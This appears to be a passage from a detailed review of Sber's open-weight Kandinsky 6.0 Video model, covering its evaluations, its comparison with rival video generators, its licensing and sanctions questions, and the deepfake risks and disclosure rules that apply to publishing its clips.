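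Both Kandinsky models beat LTX 2.5 on lip-sync, desynchronization, text-audio match and audio aesthetics, as you would expect if training raised these scores more than it raised quality. A model that really learned to synchronize would also do well on the synchronization scores, though. But LTX 2.5 had a better word error rate than either Kandinsky model, even though word error rate was also a reward, measured with a different speech recognizer. On audio-video match, which is loosely related to the AV-Align reward, Pro beat LTX 2.5 but Lite didn't. In a human comparison of results from before and after reinforcement learning, the later results had a preference share of 62 percent, which shows that at least some of the improvement was real.

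The overlap may also help explain the disagreement about sound in general. Pro leads by only about 1 percent in audio aesthetics, a measure it trained on. Annotators, who listened for specific defects such as muffled sound, clipping and noise, preferred LTX 2.5's overall audio quality.

For synchronization, the human result deserves more weight because a clip has to convince viewers, and the automatic measure agrees only modestly with their judgments. But LTX 2.5's lead in the human result includes many ties and has no reported significance, so it doesn't show that LTX 2.5 is much better. The two models are probably close overall, with Kandinsky perhaps ahead on lip sync. VABench's 24 percent difference in desynchronization doesn't show that people would notice a difference that large.

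Kandinsky Lab could run VABench on the version that preceded reinforcement learning. If that version was already ahead of LTX 2.5 on lip-sync and desynchronization, the rewards can't be the main reason for the lead. The lab could also report the human votes separately for speech and for impacts, which would show whether each model is better at a different kind of synchronization.

### The gain over Kandinsky 5.0

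Kandinsky 5.0 Video Pro produces silent video, so annotators comparing it with Kandinsky 6.0 Video Pro ignored the sound and answered only the questions about the picture. They preferred the newer model on every criterion, both for videos generated from text and for those generated from a starting image. The gains were large for visual quality and for following the prompt, moderate for realistic motion, and smaller for camera movement in videos generated from text.

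The video network is the same size in both versions, so extra parameters for the picture can't explain the improvement. It more likely comes from the new captions, the expert-selected clips and reinforcement learning. The connection to the audio stream may also help the picture, but Kandinsky Lab didn't test this separately.

The results support Sber's statement that people, animals and objects move more naturally. Sber also says the improvement is especially noticeable in clips with fast movement or a change of viewpoint, but the human test doesn't report results for such clips separately. The question about camera movement comes closest to testing this for changes of viewpoint, and it showed the smallest gain when video was generated from text.

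The clip length and resolution in this test are also unclear. Version 5.0 can generate ten-second clips at a higher native resolution, and a ten-second clip has twice as long to develop a fault as a five-second one. If Kandinsky Lab compared full-length clips, version 5.0 was at a disadvantage on artifacts. Limiting both models to five seconds would have been fairer, but would not have shown the older model's ability to generate longer clips.

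### What would 71 percent mean?

A 71 percent figure attributed to Sber is hard to trace to a particular test. It doesn't appear in VSE42.RU's version of the launch announcement, and Kandinsky Lab's written account of the comparison with version 5.0 describes the gains without giving an overall percentage. The figure may come from that comparison, which the developers ran themselves on clips judged without sound. If so, it doesn't apply to speech or synchronization.

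Even then, its meaning would depend on the criterion and the treatment of ties. These three results could all appear as "71 percent":

| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only outright wins | 71 | 20 | 9 |
| Give half of the ties to each model | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Ignore ties | 41 | 42 | 17 |

The new model wins every comparison, but it wins almost three quarters of all pairs in the first and fewer than half in the last. The last row has the same numbers as the synchronization result for reinforcement learning, which may be a coincidence. That synchronization result compares two training stages of version 6.0, so it isn't evidence of a gain over 5.0. Without the votes behind it, the 71 percent figure adds nothing to the detailed results.

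### Independent tests

As of early December 2026, there was no known independent test of Kandinsky 6.0 Video and no known ranking for it on a public leaderboard. Hua and colleagues have no connection to Sber, but they published their results ten months before the model's release, and it was Kandinsky Lab that ran their benchmark on it. The developers' claim that Pro has the best lip-sync among the evaluated models comes from a comparison with only one outside model, LTX 2.5.

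The weights and the benchmark are public, so other people can repeat the test. Generating one clip for each of the 778 text prompts with the distilled Pro model in SD would take about 19 hours on an H100, or a little over two days on an RTX 4090. This would also test the faster version that most people will probably run, since the published scores are for the models after reinforcement learning and apparently before distillation.

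If you have a particular kind of video in mind, a small human test takes less work and is more useful. Generating videos for fifty prompts takes a little over three hours on an RTX 4090. With as many ties as in the example above, fifty pairs give a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a clear preference but not a slight one.

A fair comparison uses prompts written before you see any results and the first clip from each model, because choosing the best of several attempts favours whichever model you tried more often. Each model should get the spoken words and sounds in the format it expects. The clips should have the same length, resolution and loudness, since a louder clip often seems better even when its sound isn't. Someone else can rename the files so that you don't know which model made which clip.

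You can then follow Kandinsky Lab's order and judge the picture in silence before turning on the sound. Speech and impact sounds should be scored separately, because the comparison with LTX 2.5 suggests that a model can be better at one than the other. To check the words, you can have someone who hasn't read the prompt write down what the speaker says. People who know the line tend to hear it even when the model gets it wrong.

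## Choosing between Kandinsky 6.0 Video and other models

Kandinsky 6.0 Video is a good choice if you want to run a model on your own computer, modify it or build a product on it. If you only want the best possible clip, several newer services make longer and sharper ones. Kandinsky compares best with its competitors on speech.

### Four more human comparisons

Kandinsky Lab also compared Pro with Google's Veo 3.1 Fast and three Chinese models: Kuaishou's Kling 2.6, MiniMax H3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Annotators answered the same questions as in the LTX 2.5 test. The table shows which model they preferred for clips made from text. An asterisk marks a lead that *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* describes as statistically significant, and a dash marks a result that its text doesn't discuss.

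| Criterion | Kling 2.6 | Veo 3.1 Fast | MiniMax H3 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall visual quality | Kling | About equal | H3* | Seedance* |
| Artifacts | Kling | Kandinsky* | H3* | Seedance* |
| Motion realism | About equal | Kandinsky, slightly | H3* | Seedance* |
| Following the visual prompt | Kandinsky, slightly | Veo* | H3* | Seedance* |
| Camera movement | – | Kandinsky* | About equal | – |
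| Speech quality | Mostly ties | Veo | Mostly ties | Kandinsky |
| Synchronization | Mostly ties | Veo* | Mostly ties | Mostly ties |
| Overall audio quality | Mostly ties | Veo* | H3* | – |
| Following the sound prompt | Kandinsky | Veo* | H3* | – |
| Solving the task as a whole | About equal | Veo* | H3* | – |

MiniMax H3 did best against Kandinsky, and results were similar when clips started from a picture. Kling 2.6 and Kandinsky were close overall. Kling's clips looked better, but Kandinsky's sound followed the prompt better, most clearly with a starting picture. When annotators had a preference on speech, synchronization or audio quality, they favored Kling.

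When both models started from a picture, Kandinsky was significantly better than Veo on four of the six visual criteria: overall quality, artifacts, camera movement and fidelity to the picture. Annotators still judged that Veo solved the task better, apparently because it followed the prompt more closely and had better sound.

Choosing between Kandinsky and Seedance 2.0 is simpler because Seedance's clips looked better and Kandinsky's speech was better, with or without a starting picture. No outside model, including LTX 2.5, had a reported significant lead over Kandinsky in speech. However, the developers don't state the language of the test prompts, so the speech results may apply mainly to English.

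The tests don't rank the other models against each other. Kandinsky beat Seedance on speech and mostly tied with H3, but that doesn't show that H3 generates better speech than Seedance, because the annotators never compared those two. The resolution each model used is also unclear. If Kandinsky's clips were in standard definition and Kling's in Full HD, some of Kling's visual lead would come from the higher resolution.

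### Most of these competitors now have newer versions

H3 appears to have been MiniMax's latest video model in October, and no successor was known by early December. The other three models were soon surpassed by stronger versions, if they hadn't been already.

Kling 4.0 was in closed testing from 28 September 2026, according to TechWeb's *可灵AI全新Kling 4.0开启内测 将于10月正式上线* (2026). It launched on 15 October, nine days after Kandinsky, according to 杨's *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (2026). Kandinsky Lab could hardly have included it in its comparison, although the jump in numbering suggests that a version newer than 2.6 already existed. Kling 4.0 generates up to 30 seconds in one pass, while a vendor's comparison page, *Kling 2.6vsKling 2.1 Master*, lists only five- and ten-second clips for 2.6.

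Veo 3.1 Fast is the quicker, cheaper version of Veo 3.1, so it wasn't Google's best model even within that generation. On 5 November Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. According to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), it generates and edits 15-second videos at a 30 percent lower price. According to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026), its clips are 50 percent longer, which implies ten seconds for its predecessor. Google still offers Veo, but Google DeepMind's model page, *Gemini Omni*, lists it under specialized models and Omni as one of the main lines.

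Seedance 2.0 came out in China early in 2026 and later reached paying users of ByteDance's video editor CapCut in several regions, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. By August the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud was advertising the model's successor in *Seedance 2.5 już dostępne*. *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes Kling 4.0 as competitive with Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 but not clearly ahead of them.

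Kandinsky's near-tie with Kling 2.6 doesn't show how it compares with Kling 4.0, and its lead over Seedance 2.0 in speech may not hold against Seedance 2.5. No known test compares Kandinsky 6.0 with any of these newer versions.

### Specifications in December 2026

The table includes two more models with downloadable weights, LTX 2.5 and MAGI-2. MAGI-2 is a preview release from Sand AI. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

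| Model | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound | Inputs besides text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 6.0 Video | 5 s | 864 × 480, upscaled to Full HD | 44 kHz | First frame | Open, MIT licence |
| Kandinsky 6.5 Video | 10 s | Up to 2K with upscaling | Yes | Several reference images, first and last frame | No open release announced |
| MiniMax H3 | 15 s | 768 pixels on the short side, 2K through MiniMax's service | 32 kHz stereo | First and last frame, or up to 12 reference files | Open, own licence with regional limits |
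| LTX 2.5 | – | Full HD in two stages | Yes | First frame | Open, licence – |
| MAGI-2 preview | – | – | Yes | Image | Open, licence – |
| Kling 4.0 | 30 s | 1080p and 4K | Stereo | Up to 15 references, 10 keyframes | Closed |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 s | – | Yes | Reference material, existing video | Closed |

Kandinsky 6.0 has the shortest confirmed clip length and the lowest confirmed native resolution. It also gives the user the least control. Kling's keyframes let you set how the scene looks at up to ten moments, while Kandinsky 6.0 lets you set only the first. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash lets you correct a clip through conversation, one change after another. With Kandinsky 6.0, you have to generate the whole clip again each time you change the prompt.

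Kandinsky has a higher sampling rate than H3, but the advantage is small. H3's 32 kHz audio can contain frequencies up to 16 kHz, and few adults hear much above that. H3's stereo is easier to notice, at least through headphones, because the sound of a car can move from one ear to the other.

Costs are harder to compare. MiniMax says in its launch post that H3 costs less than a third as much per second of 2K video as "mainstream models", but doesn't name those models. Google cut its price by 30%, but if it charges by the second, a full-length 15-second clip from Omni 1.2 Flash still costs 5% more than a ten-second clip did before (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05).

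If you already own an RTX 4090, making a standard-definition clip at home with the distilled Pro model costs about one cent in electricity, at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The card is rated at 450 watts and takes four minutes per clip, so it uses about 0.03 kilowatt-hours. This makes Kandinsky attractive for work that needs hundreds of attempts, provided the quality is good enough.

### MiniMax H3, the main open alternative

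H3 is the most serious competitor for people who want to run a model themselves. It has 33 billion parameters, only slightly more than Pro, and beat Pro on most criteria. MiniMax's model card for H3 lists Russian among 11 languages with stable support for dialogue.

H3 also handles large frames more efficiently. Its autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 16, and the network then groups the cells two by two, so one token covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. A five-second widescreen clip at 768p needs about 32,000 video tokens, while Kandinsky needs 50,220 for a clip with less than half as many pixels. A 15-second clip raises H3's total to about 93,000 tokens, so full attention compares 8.7 billion pairs of tokens, more than three times as many as in a Kandinsky clip. MiniMax trained H3 to skip many of these pairs, but the first open release doesn't include the code to do this.

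MiniMax also released only the second of H3's three parts, the one that generates the 768p clip. The first part turns the user's request and reference files into a long, structured description. MiniMax calls this part critical to the quality of the result but offers it only as an online service. You can write such descriptions yourself using the published guide, but this takes practice. Kandinsky Lab doesn't state whether it tested H3 with this service, so a home user's results could be worse than those in the comparison.

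The unreleased third part produces the 2K version by running H3 again on the 768p clip, the prompt and the reference files. This design is better than Kandinsky's for small lettering because the network still has the text of a sign when it redraws the letters, while Kandinsky's upscaler has only the blurred pixels. However, Kandinsky's upscaler works offline.

Both models are large for a home computer. vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running the model, lists one of H3's two generating networks at 66.3 GB and the text encoder at 51.5 GB. Compressed versions are much smaller. Atlas Cloud puts the smallest working combination at 42.5 GB and cites ComfyUI's statement that a 12 GB graphics card can run it if the rest stays in main memory. H3 has no published generation times on home cards to compare with Kandinsky's.

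The licence may settle the choice. Kandinsky's MIT licence has no regional limits, but MiniMax explains in *Any License Question Ask here!* that its licence for the open weights excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. People there can apply for permission or use MiniMax's online service, which is available worldwide. Commercial use of MiniMax's weights on your own hardware brings further conditions, which Atlas Cloud and Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* describe differently.

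MAGI-2 is mainly of interest to developers for now. Sand AI's *MAGI-2-preview* files take up 307 GB, including a text encoder with 27 billion parameters. LTX 2.5 is easier to judge because Kandinsky Lab tested it in more detail. Kandinsky is a better choice than LTX 2.5 for speech quality and for the look of clips made from text, but LTX 2.5 is better for overall audio quality.

### Kandinsky 6.5 Video

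Sber presented Kandinsky 6.5 Video on 26 November 2026, seven weeks after releasing 6.0. Its main new feature combines people, objects and places from several photographs in one clip. CNews describes an advertisement made from pictures of a presenter, a product and a shop. The model places the presenter in the shop with the product and is meant to keep the appearance of all three consistent throughout.

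Users can also set both the first and last frames, such as a room before and after renovation, and the model generates the action between them. According to Sber's announcement in VSE42.RU, users can combine these functions, for example by fixing both ends of a scene and adding a character who appears in the middle.

Sber also promises noticeably better sound effects, music and speech, but its announcement contains no test against 6.0.

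As of early December, Sber had not announced open weights for the 6.5 video model, so developers can't run or modify it themselves, though GigaChat users can use its new functions. The open SR 2.0 upscaler, which raises 6.5's clips to 2K, may still help people who use 6.0. An upscaler works on finished video, so they should be able to make a standard-definition clip with 6.0 and enlarge it with SR 2.0. No published test shows how well this works.

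GigaChat users have little need for 6.0 now that 6.5 is available. The remaining reasons to use 6.0 come from having its weights, and they hold even if other models make better clips, as long as 6.0's are good enough. A studio can fine-tune the model on its own cartoon character, a researcher can alter one layer and measure the effect on lip-sync, and a company can process confidential pictures without uploading them. The model also stays the same for as long as you keep the files, whereas an online service can replace its model, as GigaChat did, and change the results for the same prompt.

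### Example: a Russian greeting made at home

Suppose a Russian-speaking family in Germany wants to send a grandmother a birthday video greeting from a cartoon bear with a samovar. They want to make it at home on their RTX 4090.

H3 would probably produce a better picture, but a cartoon on a phone screen doesn't need the finest texture. H3's open licence also doesn't cover Germany without an application. One user in MiniMax's discussion pointed out that the application form requires a company name, which a family doesn't have. Kandinsky 6.0 doesn't have these restrictions. It was trained on captions in Russian and English, and on a large collection of Russian cultural subjects that should help with the samovar.

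The family could use this line:

> С днём рождения, бабушка! Мы тебя любим!

It means "Happy birthday, Grandma! We love you!" and has seven words, the most that fit comfortably into a clip with Russian speech. The bear should face the camera in a medium close-up. Writing "днём" with the letter ё, which many Russians replace with е, removes one possible cause of mispronunciation.

Four drafts with the distilled Pro model and one final run in Full HD take about 22 minutes. A Russian speaker should choose among the drafts by ear, because a low word error rate doesn't guarantee natural Russian. Stress can fall on almost any syllable of a Russian word, and a speech recognizer may transcribe a word correctly even when the stress is wrong.

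In Russia the choice would be less clear. H3's regional exclusions don't apply there, and H3 can make a greeting three times as long. GigaChat with 6.5 would be the easiest option for anyone who doesn't mind using an online service.

### Example: a fifteen-second advertisement

Suppose a coffee roaster wants a 15-second advertisement in which a presenter stands in the shop, holds up a bag with a readable brand name and talks about the coffee.

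Kandinsky 6.0 is a poor choice for this video. It would need three separate clips, and the presenter's voice could change at each cut. The only image it accepts is a first frame, so you can't supply separate pictures of the presenter, the bag and the shop. The small print on the bag would probably be unreadable. Kandinsky 6.5 accepts separate pictures but would still need two clips.

H3 through MiniMax's online service fits the job better. The roaster can supply three photographs and a short recording of the presenter's voice, which is four of the 12 files allowed. At the speaking rate used earlier, there is time for (15 − 1) × 2.5 = 35 words of English. It makes sense to draft at the cheaper 768p setting and pay for 2K only once the words and movements are right. Kling 4.0 is a good alternative if particular images have to appear at particular moments, since keyframes can set both.

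One long clip can require more generated video than several short ones, though. Suppose each five-second part has a 60 percent chance of being usable, independently of the others. Three separate clips then take 3 / 0.6 = 5 attempts on average, or 25 seconds of generated video. A continuous 15-second clip is usable only if all three parts are, and the chance of that is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. It therefore takes about 4.6 attempts on average, or 70 seconds of video. Tools that can repair part of a clip reduce this difference, but a roaster who pays by the second may still save money by planning three separate shots.

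Planning in shots also makes Kandinsky 6.0 usable, if the roaster is willing to change the script so that nobody speaks on screen. One clip could show beans falling into the roasting machine, another coffee pouring into a cup, and the last a plain bag on the counter. A recorded narrator would speak over all three clips, and the roaster would add the brand name to the bag in a video editor.

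## Publishing clips and building services on the model

Before publishing a Kandinsky clip or offering the model to others, you need to check more than the MIT licence. The network that decodes the picture comes from Tencent, whose licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Sanctions on Sberbank complicate even a free download, and a software licence doesn't give you permission to use a real person's face.

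### What the MIT licence permits

In a launch statement carried by the Tyumen news site NewsProm.Ru, Frolov promised developers the model "free and without restrictions". The MIT licence has almost the same wording. Its standard text, which Tencent (2024) reprints in the legal notices for HunyuanVideo, lets anyone use, copy, change, publish, distribute and sell the software, provided that every copy, or substantial part of one, includes the copyright notice and the licence text.

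A studio that sells an app containing Kandinsky's weights therefore has to include the notice. A website that runs the model on its own servers and sends customers only the finished clips doesn't have to, because it doesn't give anyone a copy of the software. The clips don't need to credit Kandinsky Lab either.

The software comes without a warranty, and the developers accept no liability, so a publisher whose clip defames someone can't recover the damages from Sber. The MIT licence also has no explicit patent clause, whereas Apache 2.0, another common open licence, grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents.

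### Components with other terms

Kandinsky Lab can license only what belongs to it, and the model needs several networks from other developers.

| Component | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and upscaler | Make and enlarge the clip | MIT |
| K-VAE | Compresses video for the upscaler | Probably MIT |
| CLIP | Encodes the prompt | MIT |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Encodes the prompt | Apache 2.0 |
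| MMAudio autoencoder | Encodes and decodes sound | Labelled MIT or CC0, with a warning about commercial use |
| HunyuanVideo autoencoder | Encodes and decodes the picture | Tencent's own licence |

The first four rows should cause little trouble. Kandinsky Lab's *KVAE 1.0* offers the first generation of its autoencoders under the MIT licence and confirms that they can be used commercially. The version in the upscaler probably has the same licence.

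The licensing of the sound autoencoder is less clear. The *MMAudio* weights have an MIT label on Hugging Face, while Cheng (2024) released them through the University of Illinois, as *Pretrained models for MMAudio*, under CC0, which gives up nearly all rights. But the developers warn in their instructions for *MMAudio* that they don't guarantee the pretrained models are suitable for commercial use. They trained the models on collections such as AudioSet and Freesound, which have their own licences. The warning doesn't forbid commercial use, but a company that sells clips does so at its own risk.

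### Tencent's licence

The main problem is the licence on the picture autoencoder, which comes from HunyuanVideo. Kandinsky can't produce any frames without it. Tencent (2025) reprints the HunyuanVideo licence in the notices for a later model. The licence grants rights everywhere except the EU, the UK and South Korea, and it forbids anyone to use the model or display its output in those three places. It defines the model to include the trained weights and other published elements, and the autoencoder's folder in the *HunyuanVideo* repository has the same licence label, so the licence very likely covers the autoencoder on its own.

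Other terms also conflict with "without restrictions":

- Anyone who passes the model on must include Tencent's licence and make its usage rules binding on the next user.
- Nobody may use the model to impersonate a person without consent or another legal right.
- Anyone who puts generated material in a public place must identify it conspicuously as machine-made.
- Military use is forbidden, as are fake reviews and false content meant to harm people or influence elections.

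Tencent claims no rights in the output, but it can end the licence if a user breaks the terms.

Kandinsky Lab trained the video stream on latents from Tencent's encoder. Tencent's licence forbids using its models or their results to improve any other AI model, except for "model derivatives", which include works based on Tencent's models. The training therefore seems to have broken the licence unless Kandinsky 6.0 counts as a derivative. If it does, Tencent's regional limits and usage rules apply to all of it, and the MIT label is misleading.

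A narrower reading is arguably right, because an autoencoder is a compression tool, and a network that works with its latents doesn't thereby copy HunyuanVideo's ability to generate video. Kandinsky Lab may also have a separate agreement with Tencent, although none is publicly known. A studio that wants to fine-tune Kandinsky on its own cartoon character has the same problem, because it must run its clips through Tencent's encoder.

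This weakens one of Kandinsky's advantages over MiniMax H3. The family in Germany who ruled out H3 because of its regional limits would still need Tencent's autoencoder, which isn't licensed there. Tencent is unlikely to take legal action over a birthday greeting, but a European company that plans to sell a service should first get a written answer from Kandinsky Lab or Tencent on whether it may use the autoencoder. Replacing it would require retraining the generator.

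### Impersonation and fraud

A user needs only a photograph for the first frame and a line of text to make a real person appear to speak. Kandinsky 6.0 doesn't accept voice recordings, so it generates the voice itself. A fake clip of a company director might fool a new supplier, but probably not an assistant who knows the director's voice.

Other tools remove this obstacle. Монахова reported in *Сбер открыл доступ к нейросети Kandinsky Avatar 1.0* that Kandinsky Avatar 1.0, for example, animates a photograph to match a recording. A fraudster could clone the director's voice with a third tool and use the result as the recording. Kandinsky 6.0's developers point to research that adds voice cloning to joint video and audio models, so someone could add it to the open weights as well.

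*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* acknowledges impersonation, disinformation, fraud and harassment as risks. The model's developers ask users not to depict real people without consent, imitate anyone's voice or appearance to deceive, or make sexual content involving minors or non-consenting adults. They also encourage users to label clips as synthetic, and ask anyone who runs a public service to add safeguards such as content moderation.

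The MIT licence doesn't make these requests binding. The report describes no watermark in the generated clips, no built-in filter and no test of how easily people could misuse the model. It mentions watermarks only as something to remove from the training data and as a fault for annotators to penalize.

Sber's launch statement doesn't mention consent or labelling either, though Sber suggests animating a family photograph, an old meme or a film still. A film still usually involves an actor's likeness and a studio's copyright. GigaChat's user agreement and the notes in the model's repository may contain further rules, and both can change after release, so it is worth reading them before each new project.

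### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Every request to a hosted service such as GigaChat goes through the operator's computers, so the operator can refuse a prompt, check an uploaded photograph, label every clip and close the account of someone who makes fakes. If users find a way around a filter, the operator can fix the filter for everyone the same day.

A user who downloads the weights controls the whole process. Even if Kandinsky Lab had included a filter or a watermark, a programmer could delete the lines of code that call it. Training the model to refuse certain requests would be harder to undo, but a small adapter of the kind used in reinforcement learning might be enough. Kandinsky Lab also can't recall the model, because existing copies would still work even if it deleted the files.

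A developer who builds a public service on the weights becomes the operator and has to supply the missing safeguards. The service should check uploaded pictures for real people and ask for evidence of consent. A prompt filter alone would miss the problem, because a harmless line such as "I recommend this fund" becomes fraudulent when the first frame shows a well-known banker. The service should also transcribe the finished clip, since the model sometimes gets words wrong and a missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

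The case for open release is still serious. Having the weights gives users privacy and independence, and it lets researchers generate as many clips as they need to train detectors. Withholding Kandinsky would also have prevented little fraud, because fraudsters had alternatives before October 2026, including LTX 2.5.

The weakness of that last argument is that every developer can make it about every release, while the tools keep getting better. In its comparisons, Kandinsky also did best on speech, the ability that matters most for impersonation. The added risk from this one model is probably small, given its five-second limit and invented voices. But a misuse test before release would have cost little compared with the training, and Kandinsky Lab could have published a detector for its own clips alongside the weights.

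### Can people and software recognize the fakes?

Research on earlier systems suggests that people can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners who compared a clone with the real speaker judged the two to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or generated, they identified the generated ones only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

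That study used only audio. Video offers more clues, such as lips that don't close on a "b" or "p". But small faults are hard to see on a phone screen, and people who expect a message from a colleague aren't looking for them.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test of detection software than most. It ran leading open detectors on deepfakes and genuine material that had circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It scored each detector by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

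The AUC of open detectors was 50 percent lower for video and 48 percent lower for audio than on older benchmarks. A video detector that had scored 0.96 would drop to 0.48, no better than chance. Commercial detectors and open ones trained further on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

Both studies are older than Kandinsky 6.0, and no known study has tested its clips. Newer detectors may do better, but newer generators also leave fewer traces, so there is no good reason to expect detectors to identify the clips easily.

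Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine clips:

fakes flagged = 0.8 × 100 = 80

genuine clips flagged = 0.1 × 9,900 = 990

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged clips, or 7.5 percent, are fake. A detector can help decide which clips a person should examine, but its result alone is weak evidence. For an urgent request for money, calling the supposed speaker on a known number is a much better check than studying the video.

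### Disclosure rules in the EU and Russia

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose that their deepfakes are artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as a generated or altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure must be clear and must reach viewers by the time they first see the clip.

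This disclosure rule covers a realistic clip of an employee, even if the employee agreed to it and every word is true, but not a cartoon bear with a samovar, because nobody would take that for a real recording. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil them. The rule doesn't apply to purely personal use.

A company that offers a video generator under its own name must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. This applies even if the company uses open weights, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50. A developer who builds a service on Kandinsky for European customers would therefore have to add the marking that Kandinsky Lab left out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

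Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. A general video service isn't a nudification app, but if it animates any uploaded photograph, people could use it as one. Its operator should test for this before launch.

In Russia, Article 152.1 of the Civil Code generally requires a person's consent before anyone publishes or uses an image of them, including video, with exceptions such as the public interest. In late 2025, State Duma deputies proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated video. That proposal or a later one may have become law, so it is worth checking before publishing in Russia. A clear label is sensible in either case, since Tencent's licence already requires one.

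### Sanctions on Sberbank

The United States, the EU and the UK all froze Sberbank's assets in 2022. In July 2025, the EU also banned most transactions with certain Russian banks, including Sberbank. Governments often change their sanctions lists, so a company should check the current versions.

Asset freezes mainly stop people from giving a sanctioned bank money or anything else of economic value. Downloading free weights from Hugging Face doesn't obviously do that. But the US order behind the freeze also forbids receiving goods or services from a sanctioned party, even without payment. It is unclear whether an open model counts as either, or whether accepting a free licence counts as a transaction under the EU's ban.

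None of the three is known to have published guidance on a free AI model from a sanctioned bank. The closest official statement is from 2022, when Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, was under US sanctions. The US Treasury said Americans could still copy the service's open-source code, put it online, and teach or write about it, as long as they didn't take part in a prohibited transaction. This suggests that studying Kandinsky's code is fairly safe, but it is less reassuring for a company that wants to earn money with the model.

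The risk grows with every contact that benefits Sberbank. Paying for its online services or signing a support contract is much riskier than downloading a file, and even sending the developers improvements to the code could count as providing a service. A business in the US, the EU or the UK should get legal advice before it installs the model. For many, the cost of that advice will be a good reason to choose LTX 2.5 instead, if its licence allows their use.

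### Example: an employee speaks for the company

Suppose a furniture maker in Kazakhstan wants a clip of its sales manager saying "Our new showroom opens on Monday." The company also sells to customers in Germany. It has a good photograph of her and a computer that can run the distilled Pro model.

1. **Check where the clip will appear.** Tencent's licence covers use in Kazakhstan but not display in the EU. Without Tencent's permission, the company should keep the clip off its German website. It should also ask its bank or lawyer whether its European business creates a sanctions problem.
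2. **Get written consent.** The agreement should include the photograph, the exact sentence, the places where the clip will appear and the date when it comes down. An employee may find it hard to refuse her employer, so she should have a real alternative, such as a clip without people.
3. **Decide whose voice to use.** Kandinsky 6.0 will give her a stranger's voice. If customers know her from the telephone, a recording and Kandinsky Avatar would be more honest, but she must agree to that as well.
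4. **Check the finished clip.** A colleague who hasn't read the script should write down what she says, because "Monday" could come out as "Sunday". She should then approve the Full HD version herself, since the upscaler may have changed her face.
5. **Label it.** A line such as "AI-generated video" should stay on the screen for all five seconds, because many people will see the clip without its caption. The company can also record the origin in the file's metadata, though some platforms remove it.
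6. **Keep the evidence.** The company should store the consent, photograph, prompt, seed and model version with the original file. If someone later circulates an altered copy, it can then show what she agreed to say.

Filming the manager with a phone would take less time than the first two steps and is probably the better choice for a single sentence from someone who works in the building.
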